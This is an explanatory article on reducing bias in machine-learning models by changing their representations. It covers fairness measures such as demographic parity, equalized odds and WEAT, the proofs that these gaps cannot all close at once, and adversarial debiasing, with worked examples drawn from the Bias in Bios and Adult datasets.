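# Reducing bias by changing a model's representations, and what it costs in performance

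## The idea that bias is an amount inside a model

In machine learning, bias mitigation means changing a model whose predictions are less accurate or less favourable for some groups of people than for others. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) mentions that institutions use models to help decide on loan applications, police deployment, bail and parole. A model learns its rules from past records, and where people discriminated, the records show it and the model tends to repeat it.

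Many of the remedies treat bias as an amount. Engineers measure it, then adjust the numbers inside the model until the measurement falls, while trying to lose as little accuracy as possible.

### From a biography to an occupation

Suppose a recruiting firm wants software that identifies a person's occupation from a short online biography. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built several classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, to do this. In their example, the biography of an invented nurse called Nancy Lee opens by stating her occupation. They remove that sentence, so the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest, such as her years of experience in patient support and diabetes. "Nurse" is the label, the correct answer that comes with each example.

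A classifier calculates with numbers, so it first turns the text into a list of them, called the representation. The part of the model that produces this list is the encoder. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried three encoders. The simplest, bag-of-words, has one position for every word in the vocabulary and puts a 1 in the position of each word the biography contains. Another looks up a word embedding for each word (a ready-made list of numbers, similar for words that people use in similar ways) and averages them. The most complex is a neural network that processes the biography forwards and backwards and learns during training how much weight to give each word. In all three, the final step computes the occupation from the representation alone. The prediction can't use any information missing from the representation, which is why so much work on fairness starts with the representation.

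The protected attribute in this example is gender. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or age, that should not wrongly affect the outcome. With the bag-of-words encoder and names and pronouns left in, the classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Mitigation tries to reduce differences like this gap of 16.5 percentage points.

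The base rate is the share of a group for whom the true label is positive. If "positive" means "surgeon", the base rate for women is the share of all the women in the data who are surgeons. This is different from the share of surgeons who are women, which was 14.6% in the test data. Base rates often differ between groups, and when they differ between women and men, knowing someone's gender helps somewhat in guessing the label.

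Deleting explicit gender words, the first thing most people would try, leaves other clues to gender in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. Their training data held 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so the classifiers could not use occupation to predict gender. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

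Ordinary words still revealed a person's gender, with "women", "husband" and "mother" among the strongest clues. So many words lean slightly towards one gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it unfeasible to delete them all. The deletions they did make narrowed the gaps between women and men and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but the neural network then put more weight on the word "women" than it had before. When the researchers gave biographies containing pronouns to the network trained without them, it put much more weight on "she" than the network trained with pronouns did. They attributed this to the embeddings, through which a network can learn about words absent from its training text.

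Tabular data has the same problem. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that a zip code can stand in for race. Dropping every column that correlates with a protected attribute may leave too little information to predict anything. So the protected attribute tends to appear in a representation as a faint pattern across many positions, with no single field to delete. Removing it requires changing the representation as a whole.

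### From prototypes to language models

This proposal dates from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which turned fairness into an optimisation problem with two competing goals. The representation should keep as much information about each person as possible, but hide whether the person belongs to the protected group. *Approaches to Fair Classification* (Pitassi and Zemel, 2019) recounts that, a year earlier, some of the same researchers had worked out a way to map people to representations so that similar people got similar ones. That method needed somebody to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, which is most of the difficulty, and it had no procedure for people outside the original set. The 2013 method learns both the mapping and part of the similarity measure from data.

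It works with a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the people's records. The representation of a person is a list of probabilities, one per prototype, with the nearer prototypes getting the higher probabilities. Training moves the prototypes around so as to make one total as small as possible:

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly

Lz is the bias term. It is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the average probability among members of the protected group and the average among everyone else. Lz is zero when the two groups spread over the prototypes in the same proportions. Lx is the error in rebuilding the original records from the prototypes, so it grows as the representation loses information. Ly is the error in predicting the label. The engineer chooses the weights Az, Ax and Ay, which set how much each goal counts relative to the others.

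A small Lz also keeps the gap in the final decisions small, although the formula has no term for that gap. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of those scores, weighted by that person's probabilities. If the two groups have the same average probabilities, they must have the same average prediction. In the arrangement Zemel and colleagues had in mind, an impartial party would build the representation, and a vendor such as a bank could then train any classifier on it.

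They tested the method on three datasets, including the Adult census data, where gender was the protected attribute. On that dataset, the probability of being mapped to any given prototype differed between women and men by at most 0.0027. They also used the representation to predict age, a task it had not been built for. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and measured discrimination fell by more than 97%. They tried two rules for choosing among versions of their model. One picked the version with the least discrimination, and the other picked the version with the highest value of accuracy minus discrimination. The second rule treats bias as a quantity on the same scale as accuracy, with a point of one worth a point of the other.

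Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, credit the 2013 paper with introducing the idea of changing the data representation to meet a fairness criterion, and they describe the method as a standard baseline. Later researchers replaced the small set of prototypes with longer lists of continuous values, which can hold more detail. From 2015, some added an adversary, a second model that trains to guess the protected attribute from the representation while the encoder trains to make it fail. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. Their team included two of the 2013 authors.

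By then, researchers were also concerned about bias in representations of language. Chouldechova and Roth describe a 2016 study of word embeddings made from Google News articles, in which "doctor" lay closer to "man" than to "woman". The embeddings represented each word as a list of numbers, so the stereotype appeared as distances between lists, which can be measured and altered. Today's large language models also represent text as lists of numbers, called activations, which they compute at each layer for every piece of text they process. Researchers now edit these activations while the model runs to lower a measured bias in its answers. Although these models have billions of learned values and the 2013 method had a few prototypes, the plan is recognisably the same.

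### How the view got its description

For years people in the field worked this way, and few described it as one view among others. Zeerak Waseem, Smarika Lulz, Joachim Bingel and Isabelle Augenstein did so in *Disembodied Machine Learning* (2021), a paper about natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. They found two conceptions of bias in earlier work on mitigation. In one, researchers imagine bias as "a finite quantity in the model" that they can minimise by altering the model's representation. A footnote adds that this work aims both to minimise discrimination and to maximise performance on a given metric.

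They gave two works as examples. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy a fairness constraint. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, add a penalty during training that discourages the model from linking people's occupations to their names. *What's in a Name?* also illustrates the kind of bias the penalty is meant to remove. A mention of coding experience should raise the predicted probability that someone is a software engineer, but there is no good reason for a mention of softball to lower it.

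"Altering the model's representation" fits these two papers loosely. Agarwal and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a black box and never look inside a representation. *BiMi Sheets*, a 2025 catalogue of mitigation methods, likewise describes their technique as a wrapper around any standard learner. Like Zemel and colleagues, both papers measure bias as a number and pursue the same two aims. Romanov and colleagues combine the gaps for all occupations into a "single score" for race bias, and another for gender bias, to make comparison easier. It therefore seems fairest to read "representation" broadly here, as whatever training has fixed inside the model, and to include both methods that act on it directly and methods that reach it through the training process.

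The other conception starts from the premise that machine learning, and optimising systems more generally, contain social bias. Waseem and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kulynych and co-authors for this view, which they share. An engineer could aim to reduce bias to zero, at least in principle, if it were a finite quantity, but not if every such system contains it.

### Two datasets that keep coming back

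Much of the evidence comes from just two datasets. One is Bias in Bios, named after its paper, which contains the biographies behind the surgeon figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The dataset holds 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The task is to predict the occupation. The protected attribute is gender, which the researchers inferred from pronouns and treated as binary. They acknowledge that this erases people who do not fit either category.

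Adult is an older, tabular dataset from a survey that the US Census Bureau carried out in 1994. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person by 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers most often take sex as the protected attribute, and sometimes race or age. Many drop the rows with missing values, which leaves 45,222. About two thirds of the people are men, and about one person in four earned more than $50,000.

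*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. This gap depends heavily on the $50,000 threshold. Ding and colleagues traced the data back to the original survey and found that the threshold was at the 76th percentile of all incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost nine in ten women in the data are therefore labeled as having a low income, so a model can score well on women by predicting a low income almost every time. A standard logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, was right for 92.7% of the women and 85% of people overall.

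That is unusual, since models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, and it affects what people conclude from the data. When Ding and colleagues lowered the income threshold to around $25,000, closing the gap between groups reduced accuracy significantly more than it did near $50,000. By their count, more than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by 2021. When fairness methods lose little accuracy on this dataset, as in the 2013 results, the choice of threshold may be part of the reason.

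Reducing bias this way involves a series of decisions. The first is how to measure the gap between groups, since there are several measures and they can disagree. The second is which method to use: training against an adversary, adding a penalty or a constraint, erasing the attribute from a finished representation, or editing a language model's activations as it runs. The base rates then determine how much accuracy must be lost whatever the method, and the engineer has to decide how strongly to apply the method and measure the loss. After that, somebody should test whether the attribute is really gone and check which groups gained and which lost. The last question is whether the chosen measure was the right target. It arguably belongs at the start, but it is easier to judge after considering the other steps.

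## Choosing the number to reduce

Reducing bias first requires choosing how to measure it. Outcome measures compare a model's predictions for two groups of people. Representation measures use the internal values the model computes before making a prediction.

### Measures of the outcome

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no prediction, written Ŷ, where 1 means yes. Y is the true label, and A is the protected attribute, which here has two values, 1 and 2. P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) is the share of group 1 that gets a yes. The simplest measure is the difference between the two groups' shares:

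demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=2)|

The measure is zero when both groups get a yes equally often, even if more people in one group qualify for it. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this condition "independence" and describe it as the most widely adopted criterion. Calculating the measure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the formula doesn't contain Y.

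The true positive rate gap covers only people whose true label is positive:

true positive rate gap = |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=2)|

The difference of 16.5 percentage points between male and female surgeons in Bias in Bios was a gap of this kind. When the gap is zero, a qualified person has the same chance of being accepted in either group, which researchers call equal opportunity. But the model could still accept many unqualified people from one group and few from the other.

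Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A). Among people with the same true label, the prediction then does not depend on group. This creates two gaps, one for each rate, so anyone who wants a single number has to combine them, for example by averaging them or taking the larger.

Accuracy parity requires only that the model be wrong equally often in both groups:

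accuracy gap = |P(Ŷ≠Y | A=1) − P(Ŷ≠Y | A=2)|

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, so a high score can hide many errors of one kind. On the Adult dataset, a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for almost nine in ten women but would miss all the high earners among them.

Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. Precision, P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A), is the share of yeses that are correct within a group. If it differs, a yes is more reliable for one group than for the other.

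### The measures applied to 1,000 applicants

*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) points out that all these gaps come from the same eight counts: the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each of the two groups. A small example shows how the gaps can conflict.

A company has 500 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 250 are qualified, a base rate of 50%. In group 2, 150 are qualified, a base rate of 30%. A perfect predictor accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the true positive rate gap is 0. But it accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, so the demographic parity gap is 0.20.

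To close that gap, the company could accept the best 40% of each group, or 200 people from each. If it can rank them perfectly, it accepts 200 of the 250 qualified people in group 1, a true positive rate of 0.8, and turns away the other 50. In group 2 it accepts all 150 qualified people, a rate of 1.0, plus 50 who are not qualified. The parity gap is now 0, but the true positive rate gap has gone from 0 to 0.20. The company makes 50 errors in each group, or 10%, so accuracy parity holds. However, the errors in group 1 are all qualified people it rejected, while the errors in group 2 are all unqualified people it accepted.

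Accepting the best 50% of each group would close both the parity gap and the true positive rate gap. All the errors would then fall in group 2, where the company would accept 100 unqualified people.

| Gap between the groups | Perfect predictor | Best 40% of each group | Best 50% of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
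| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In both adjusted columns, the two groups' error rates add up to 0.20, the lowest total possible when the parity gap is zero.

Whether the perfect predictor is the fairest option depends on how accurate the labels are. If 30% of group 2 really are qualified, the parity gap reflects a real difference between the applicants. If biased assessors failed to recognise qualified people in group 2, the predictor reproduces all their mistakes, and the true positive rate gap is still 0.

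### Why the gaps cannot all close

Two proofs show that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* restates one of them, Alexandra Chouldechova's from 2017. It shows that when two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no classifier that makes some errors cannot satisfy equalized odds and also give its predictions the same meaning in both groups. Predictions have the same meaning if the share of truly positive people is equal across groups among those who got a yes, and also among those who got a no.

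The reason is a short piece of arithmetic, which holds within each group:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [true positive rate / false positive rate]

Equalized odds makes the last fraction the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, precision has to differ too. Suppose the company's classifier finds 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and wrongly accepts 10% of the unqualified ones. In group 1 it makes 200 correct acceptances and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. In group 2 it makes 120 correct acceptances and 35 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. A classifier that never wrongly accepts anyone avoids this difference, with 100% precision in both groups. But if it rejects some qualified people, they make up a larger share of the rejected in group 1 than in group 2.

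The company could instead equalise precision and the true positive rate, and let the false positive rates differ. If it gives 200 correct and 50 wrong yeses in group 1, and 120 correct and 30 wrong yeses in group 2, precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group. The false positive rate is 20% in group 1 and 9% in group 2.

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result, also published in 2017, for models that give each person a score between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions, which Kim and colleagues list. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are truly positive. Balance for the positive class means that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for truly negative people. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal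 base rates or the predictions are perfect.

This proof is also short. Call the average score of truly positive people m₁ and that of truly negative people m₀. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which rearranges to p·(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)·m₀

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of p. That is possible only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

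Both results are about exact equality, so all the gaps can still be small at once when base rates are close or the model is nearly perfect. With base rates of 50% and 30% and a model of ordinary accuracy, they can't all be small, and somebody has to choose which gap to reduce.

### Measures inside the representation

Mutual information measures how much a representation, written Z, reveals about the protected attribute:

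I(Z;A) = Σ P(A=a) · D( P(Z | A=a) ‖ P(Z) )

The sum runs over the groups. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of representations in one group with the distribution for everyone. Mutual information is zero when both groups have the same distribution, so Z can't be used to infer anything about a person's group. With two groups of equal size and logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1 bit, which means a person's group can be determined exactly from Z.

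If the mutual information between Z and the group is zero, every predictor that uses only Z has a demographic parity gap of zero, because processing Z cannot add information about the group. Requiring zero mutual information is therefore a strict version of demographic parity, and it has the same drawback when base rates differ. Mutual information can also look negligible when the difference in outcomes is large. In the applicant example, the perfect predictor's output contains only about 0.03 bits of information about a person's group, but its parity gap is 0.20.

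Calculating mutual information requires knowing how the representations are distributed, and for lists of hundreds of continuous values engineers can only estimate that. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids the problem by comparing people in pairs. For n people, its usual estimate is

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K is a table of the similarity between each pair of representations, calculated by a function called a kernel. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two representations and σ is a width the engineer chooses. L is a table with a 1 for each pair of people in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. H subtracts the row and column averages from the tables. Taking the trace, tr, is then equivalent to multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when people in the same group have more similar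 representations than people in different groups. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the score is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent, which is also true of mutual information. The size of the score depends on the kernel, so scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

Association scores apply to the representations of words. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and co-authors published in 2017. For gender, the calculation starts with a score for each word w:

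s(w) = average cos(w, male words) − average cos(w, female words)

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s(w) means that the word is closer to words like "he" and "brother" than to words like "she" and "sister". WEAT then compares two lists of words, such as mathematics words and arts words:

WEAT effect size = (average s over list 1 − average s over list 2) / standard deviation of s over both lists

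The ideal value is zero, which means both lists lean equally towards the male words on average. Individual words can still lean strongly.

Caliskan and co-authors built WEAT to reproduce results from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of people's associations. Other researchers later used it to judge whether a model was biased. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 papers from major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no research confirming that lowering such a score makes the finished system fairer.

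### Whether a lower internal number brings fairer predictions

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this on hundreds of trained models. They trained word embeddings, measured WEAT, built the embeddings into a system and measured how much worse the system performed for one group than for another. Some systems worked out which person a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution), and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers then made the embeddings more or less stereotyped and took both measurements again. If WEAT were a good guide to the performance gap, the two should rise and fall together.

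No relationship held across all the experiments. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation in word2vec embeddings and none in fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in true positive rates when the researchers altered finished embeddings, and negatively when they altered the training text. The Spanish systems showed no consistent pattern.

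One objection is that the two measurements often covered different stereotypes. WEAT compared words for mathematics, science or careers with words for arts or family, while the coreference test used occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the test data itself. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the embeddings in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For coreference, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the old word lists.

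The objection was partly right. But Katô and Miyao had also used the occupation words to alter the embeddings, so the words they changed, the words they measured and the words in the test were largely the same. For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the outcome depends on more than individual words. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a performance gap of around 0.1.

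Work on language models showed the same sensitivity. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that, in five language models trained further on Bias in Bios, a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the predictions, while other internal scores correlated less. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisits an internal measure that had correlated strongly with outcomes when both came from the same dataset. When the internal measure came from a different dataset, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025, meaning that one explained 2.5% of the variation in the other).

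Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that we should not expect a connection between the biased associations a model learns and how fairly it performs for different groups of users. They imagine a population in which southerners use "northern" as a negative word and northerners never use it. A model that learns to detect negative opinions will associate "northern" with negativity. Removing that association makes the model worse at understanding southerners and no better at understanding northerners. Debiasing the word for a group helps that group as users only if its members use the word more than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues found little support in the social sciences for the idea that groups do so, apart from slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

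They then compared 13 language models. Their three association scores measured how strongly each model linked occupations to "he" or "she". For the outcome, they used sentences with a missing word that women and men had filled in, and measured how much better the model's guesses matched one gender's answers than the other's. One version of this measure counted only the model's top guess, and the other gave partial credit when the human answer ranked lower. They concluded that bias and fairness were uncorrelated, but reported only whether each correlation was positive or negative.

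The scores they list support a weaker conclusion. When the direction of the bias is ignored, five of the six correlations lie between about −0.15 and 0.19, but the sixth, between one version of WEAT and the gap with partial credit, is about 0.61. Its sign is the one we would expect if internal scores were reliable. With 13 models and six comparisons, this correlation may be due to chance. Still, the data are better evidence that the relationship is unreliable than that the measures are independent.

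A similar problem arises with chatbots, because companies often judge them by short benchmark questions. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared one such benchmark with "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects" (RUTEd) evaluations. The benchmark gave a model an occupation followed by "is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. The RUTEd evaluations had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, covering 40 occupations.

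Lum and colleagues calculated three scores for each task. Neutrality is the average of |p_m − p_f| and skew is the average of p_m − p_f, where p_m and p_f are the probabilities of male and female text for an occupation. The stereotype score is the average probability of text that fits the occupation's usual gender minus that of text that goes against it. Zero is ideal for all three. Across seven models, the rank correlations between benchmark and realistic use ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the model that was least biased on the benchmark was not the least biased in realistic use.

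With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models, such as Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, are also several generations old. But a model's bias on one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories, also did not reliably predict its bias on another, such as writing language exercises. The average correlations between realistic tasks were between 0.04 and 0.18.

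*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), however, cites studies that found stronger links when people adapt a model through prompts or use it to write summaries. The result also depends on what researchers correlate. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) describes a comparison across occupations, which tests whether a model links the same ones to men before and after it receives a task prompt. A model could keep that pattern even if its overall score were useless for choosing between models. But Lum and colleagues found no link across occupations in the Llama-2 models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) also reports a negative finding.

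These studies mostly concern association scores. They don't affect the mathematical guarantee that zero mutual information brings demographic parity, but that guarantee doesn't cover the other outcome gaps. Cabello and colleagues cite work by Shen and co-authors that found no relation between how easily an author's protected attributes could be detected from a representation and how evenly the model performed. Internal scores seem to work best when the words or data used to compute them closely match the application, but checking whether the match is close enough still requires measuring the outcome.

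### Which measure suits which setting

The demographic parity gap is most useful when the labels are suspect, for example because they record past hiring decisions, or when the aim is to distribute an opportunity evenly. It can also be used without labels. Its weakness is that a company could close the gap by choosing people carefully from one group and at random from the other.

If the labels are trustworthy and a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a job interview, the true positive rate gap is usually the better choice, because it measures whether qualified people from different groups have the same chance of getting that benefit. Equalized odds is better when false positives and false negatives both hurt people. In hate speech detection, for example, a false positive censors a harmless post and a false negative leaves abuse online. The accuracy gap suits services where any error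 harms the user about equally, such as speech recognition for speakers of different dialects. When a judge or doctor interprets a score as a probability, calibration within each group matters more, since the same score should mean the same risk for everyone.

Unlike an outcome gap, mutual information and HSIC can be measured before anyone trains a classifier on the representation. They are therefore useful when the people who build the representation don't know what others will use it for, as in the arrangement Zemel and colleagues had in mind, but only if the goal is demographic parity.

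Association scores are good for describing stereotypes in a collection of texts, a use Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a hiring tool is fair. For a language model that writes text, measuring the text it produces in its intended use is safer. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a teacher who worries about the balance of women and men in language exercises would need to test the model on those exercises.

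## Training the model against an adversary

Engineers can reduce a chosen gap by training the model against an adversary that tries to guess each person's protected attribute. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought this method to fairness from domain adaptation, where engineers want a model that learned from one kind of data, such as studio photographs, to work on another, such as phone snapshots. They train the model to produce representations that don't reveal which kind of data an input came from. Edwards and Storkey applied the method to groups of people instead of kinds of data.

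### The objective

The encoder f turns a person's data x into a representation z. From z, a predictor g predicts the label y and the adversary h guesses the protected attribute a. The task loss, L_task, is high when the predictor is wrong, and the adversary's loss, L_adv, is high when the adversary is wrong. Training looks for

min over f and g, max over h: L_task(g(f(x)), y) − λ · L_adv(h(f(x)), a)

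Training adjusts the adversary to maximize this expression, which lowers L_adv and makes the adversary better at guessing the attribute. It adjusts the encoder and predictor to minimize the expression, which favors good predictions and a high L_adv. The strength λ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets relative to predicting the label. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Like Zemel and colleagues, Edwards and Storkey added a third term for the error in reconstructing x from z. This term keeps the representation useful for other tasks.

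### One training step

For each adjustable value in a neural network, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. This rate is called the gradient. The program calculates gradients backwards, from the network's output to its input, then moves each value a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adversarial training complicates this because the program must adjust the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise that same loss.

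*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward direction the layer leaves z unchanged. In the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes z for a small batch of people.
2. The predictor and the adversary make their guesses from z, and the program calculates both losses.
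3. The program adjusts the predictor to lower L_task and the adversary to lower L_adv.
4. The gradient of L_adv passes back through the reversal layer and changes sign. The program adds it to the gradient of L_task and adjusts the encoder according to the sum.

Suppose one number in z is high for biographies that mention patient care. Raising it helps the predictor recognise nurses, so the gradient of the task loss is negative, say −0.3. Raising it also helps the adversary, because most nurses in the data are women, so the gradient of the adversary's loss is also negative, say −0.5. With λ = 1, the encoder receives a gradient of −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers the number. With λ = 0.2, the gradient is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 and the encoder raises the number. The two effects cancel at λ = 0.6. A large λ therefore removes useful evidence about occupation when it is also good evidence about gender.

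Edwards and Storkey did without the reversal layer. They alternated, using one batch to update the adversary and the next to update everything else.

### What a perfect adversary measures

Madras and colleagues proved that the adversary's success limits the demographic parity gap. They score the adversary like this:

score = share of group 1 it identifies correctly + share of group 2 it identifies correctly − 1

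Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. The best score any adversary could reach is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of z. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The proof uses the fact that any predictor can also be used as an adversary. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the perfect predictor accepted 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. An adversary could guess "group 1" for everyone accepted and "group 2" for everyone rejected. It would be right for 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 2, so its score would be 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.20, which equals the parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high. So if training lowers the best possible score to 0.05, no predictor that uses only z can have a parity gap above 0.05.

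Many systems instead use the log loss, which penalises the adversary for giving a low probability to the correct group. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, showed that the encoder then minimises the mutual information between z and the attribute. The best adversary outputs the true probability of each group given z, and its average loss equals H(A|Z), the uncertainty about the group that remains when z is known. Mutual information is

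I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

H(A) is constant for a given dataset, so raising the adversary's loss lowers the mutual information by the same amount. Engineers can therefore reduce the mutual information without estimating it directly.

Another distance is the Wasserstein distance, how far, on average, one group's points would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, trained a "critic" to estimate it, arguing that an adversary that predicts the attribute can be too difficult to optimise against. But their critic was a linear function, which can detect a difference between the groups' averages but not a difference in their spread.

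All these guarantees assume the best possible adversary. A real adversary stops learning at some point, so its score is only a lower bound on how far apart the groups are.

### What the adversary receives

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary only the model's output, whereas Edwards and Storkey gave it the representation. The output is usually one number, so a very simple adversary can be enough even when the model is complex. The model can also keep information about the group internally, as long as its predictions don't reveal it.

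Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data. The inputs were the protected attribute r and a measurement u that tended to be higher when r was 1. An ordinary model gave each input a weight of about 0.7. After adversarial training, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r. The model had learned to use r to subtract r's influence on u, which it could not have done without r in the data.

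Madras and colleagues pointed out that a perfect adversary with access only to the output has the same effect as adding the gap itself to the training loss. They preferred to give the adversary the representation z, because this protects people when someone else later uses z for another purpose. They tested this on the Heritage Health dataset, which holds the insurance claims and medical records of over 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its representations for ten new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would claim for a particular type of illness.

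The unfairness score for each task was the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Its average over the ten tasks was 0.26 for classifiers trained on the raw data, 0.25 with an output adversary and 0.16 with a representation adversary. The paper's text describes the improvement as about 20%, which is less than these scores imply. The representation adversary gave the fairest result on seven tasks, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the other reused representations. This is decent evidence for using a representation adversary when the later tasks are unknown, but the argument for it is weaker when a company trains one model for one decision.

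The engineer also decides whether to show the adversary the true label, and this changes which gap the training closes. Without the label, the adversary can use any connection between the prediction and the group, so the training enforces demographic parity. Even the perfect predictor in the applicant example would count as biased, because accepted applicants are more likely than rejected ones to belong to group 1. With the label, a perfect prediction gives the adversary no additional information. Predictions help it only if they differ between groups among people with the same label, so the training enforces equalized odds. To enforce equal opportunity, the engineer can train the adversary only on people whose true label is positive.

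Madras and colleagues compared the three versions on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. When they required a small gap on a given fairness measure, the version designed for that measure tended to keep the most accuracy. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

### The adversary's training data

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, found that the examples given to the adversary also affect which kind of fairness results. They used gradient reversal on the Adult dataset and averaged ten runs for each setting. Before mitigation, accuracy was 82.3%, the parity gap was 0.19, the true positive rate gap was 0.06, and the gap in correct predictions among low earners was 0.11.

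Training the adversary only on high earners narrowed the true positive rate gap the most, while using only low earners narrowed the gap among low earners the most. A sample with equal numbers of both helped on every measure. Accuracy generally fell as the gaps narrowed.

When the sample had equal numbers of women and men, the gaps narrowed much more and the results varied less from run to run, although accuracy fell further. When one group is much larger, an adversary can achieve a low loss by nearly always guessing that group, so the encoder learns little from it. Madras and colleagues addressed this problem by averaging the adversary's errors within each group and then adding the averages.

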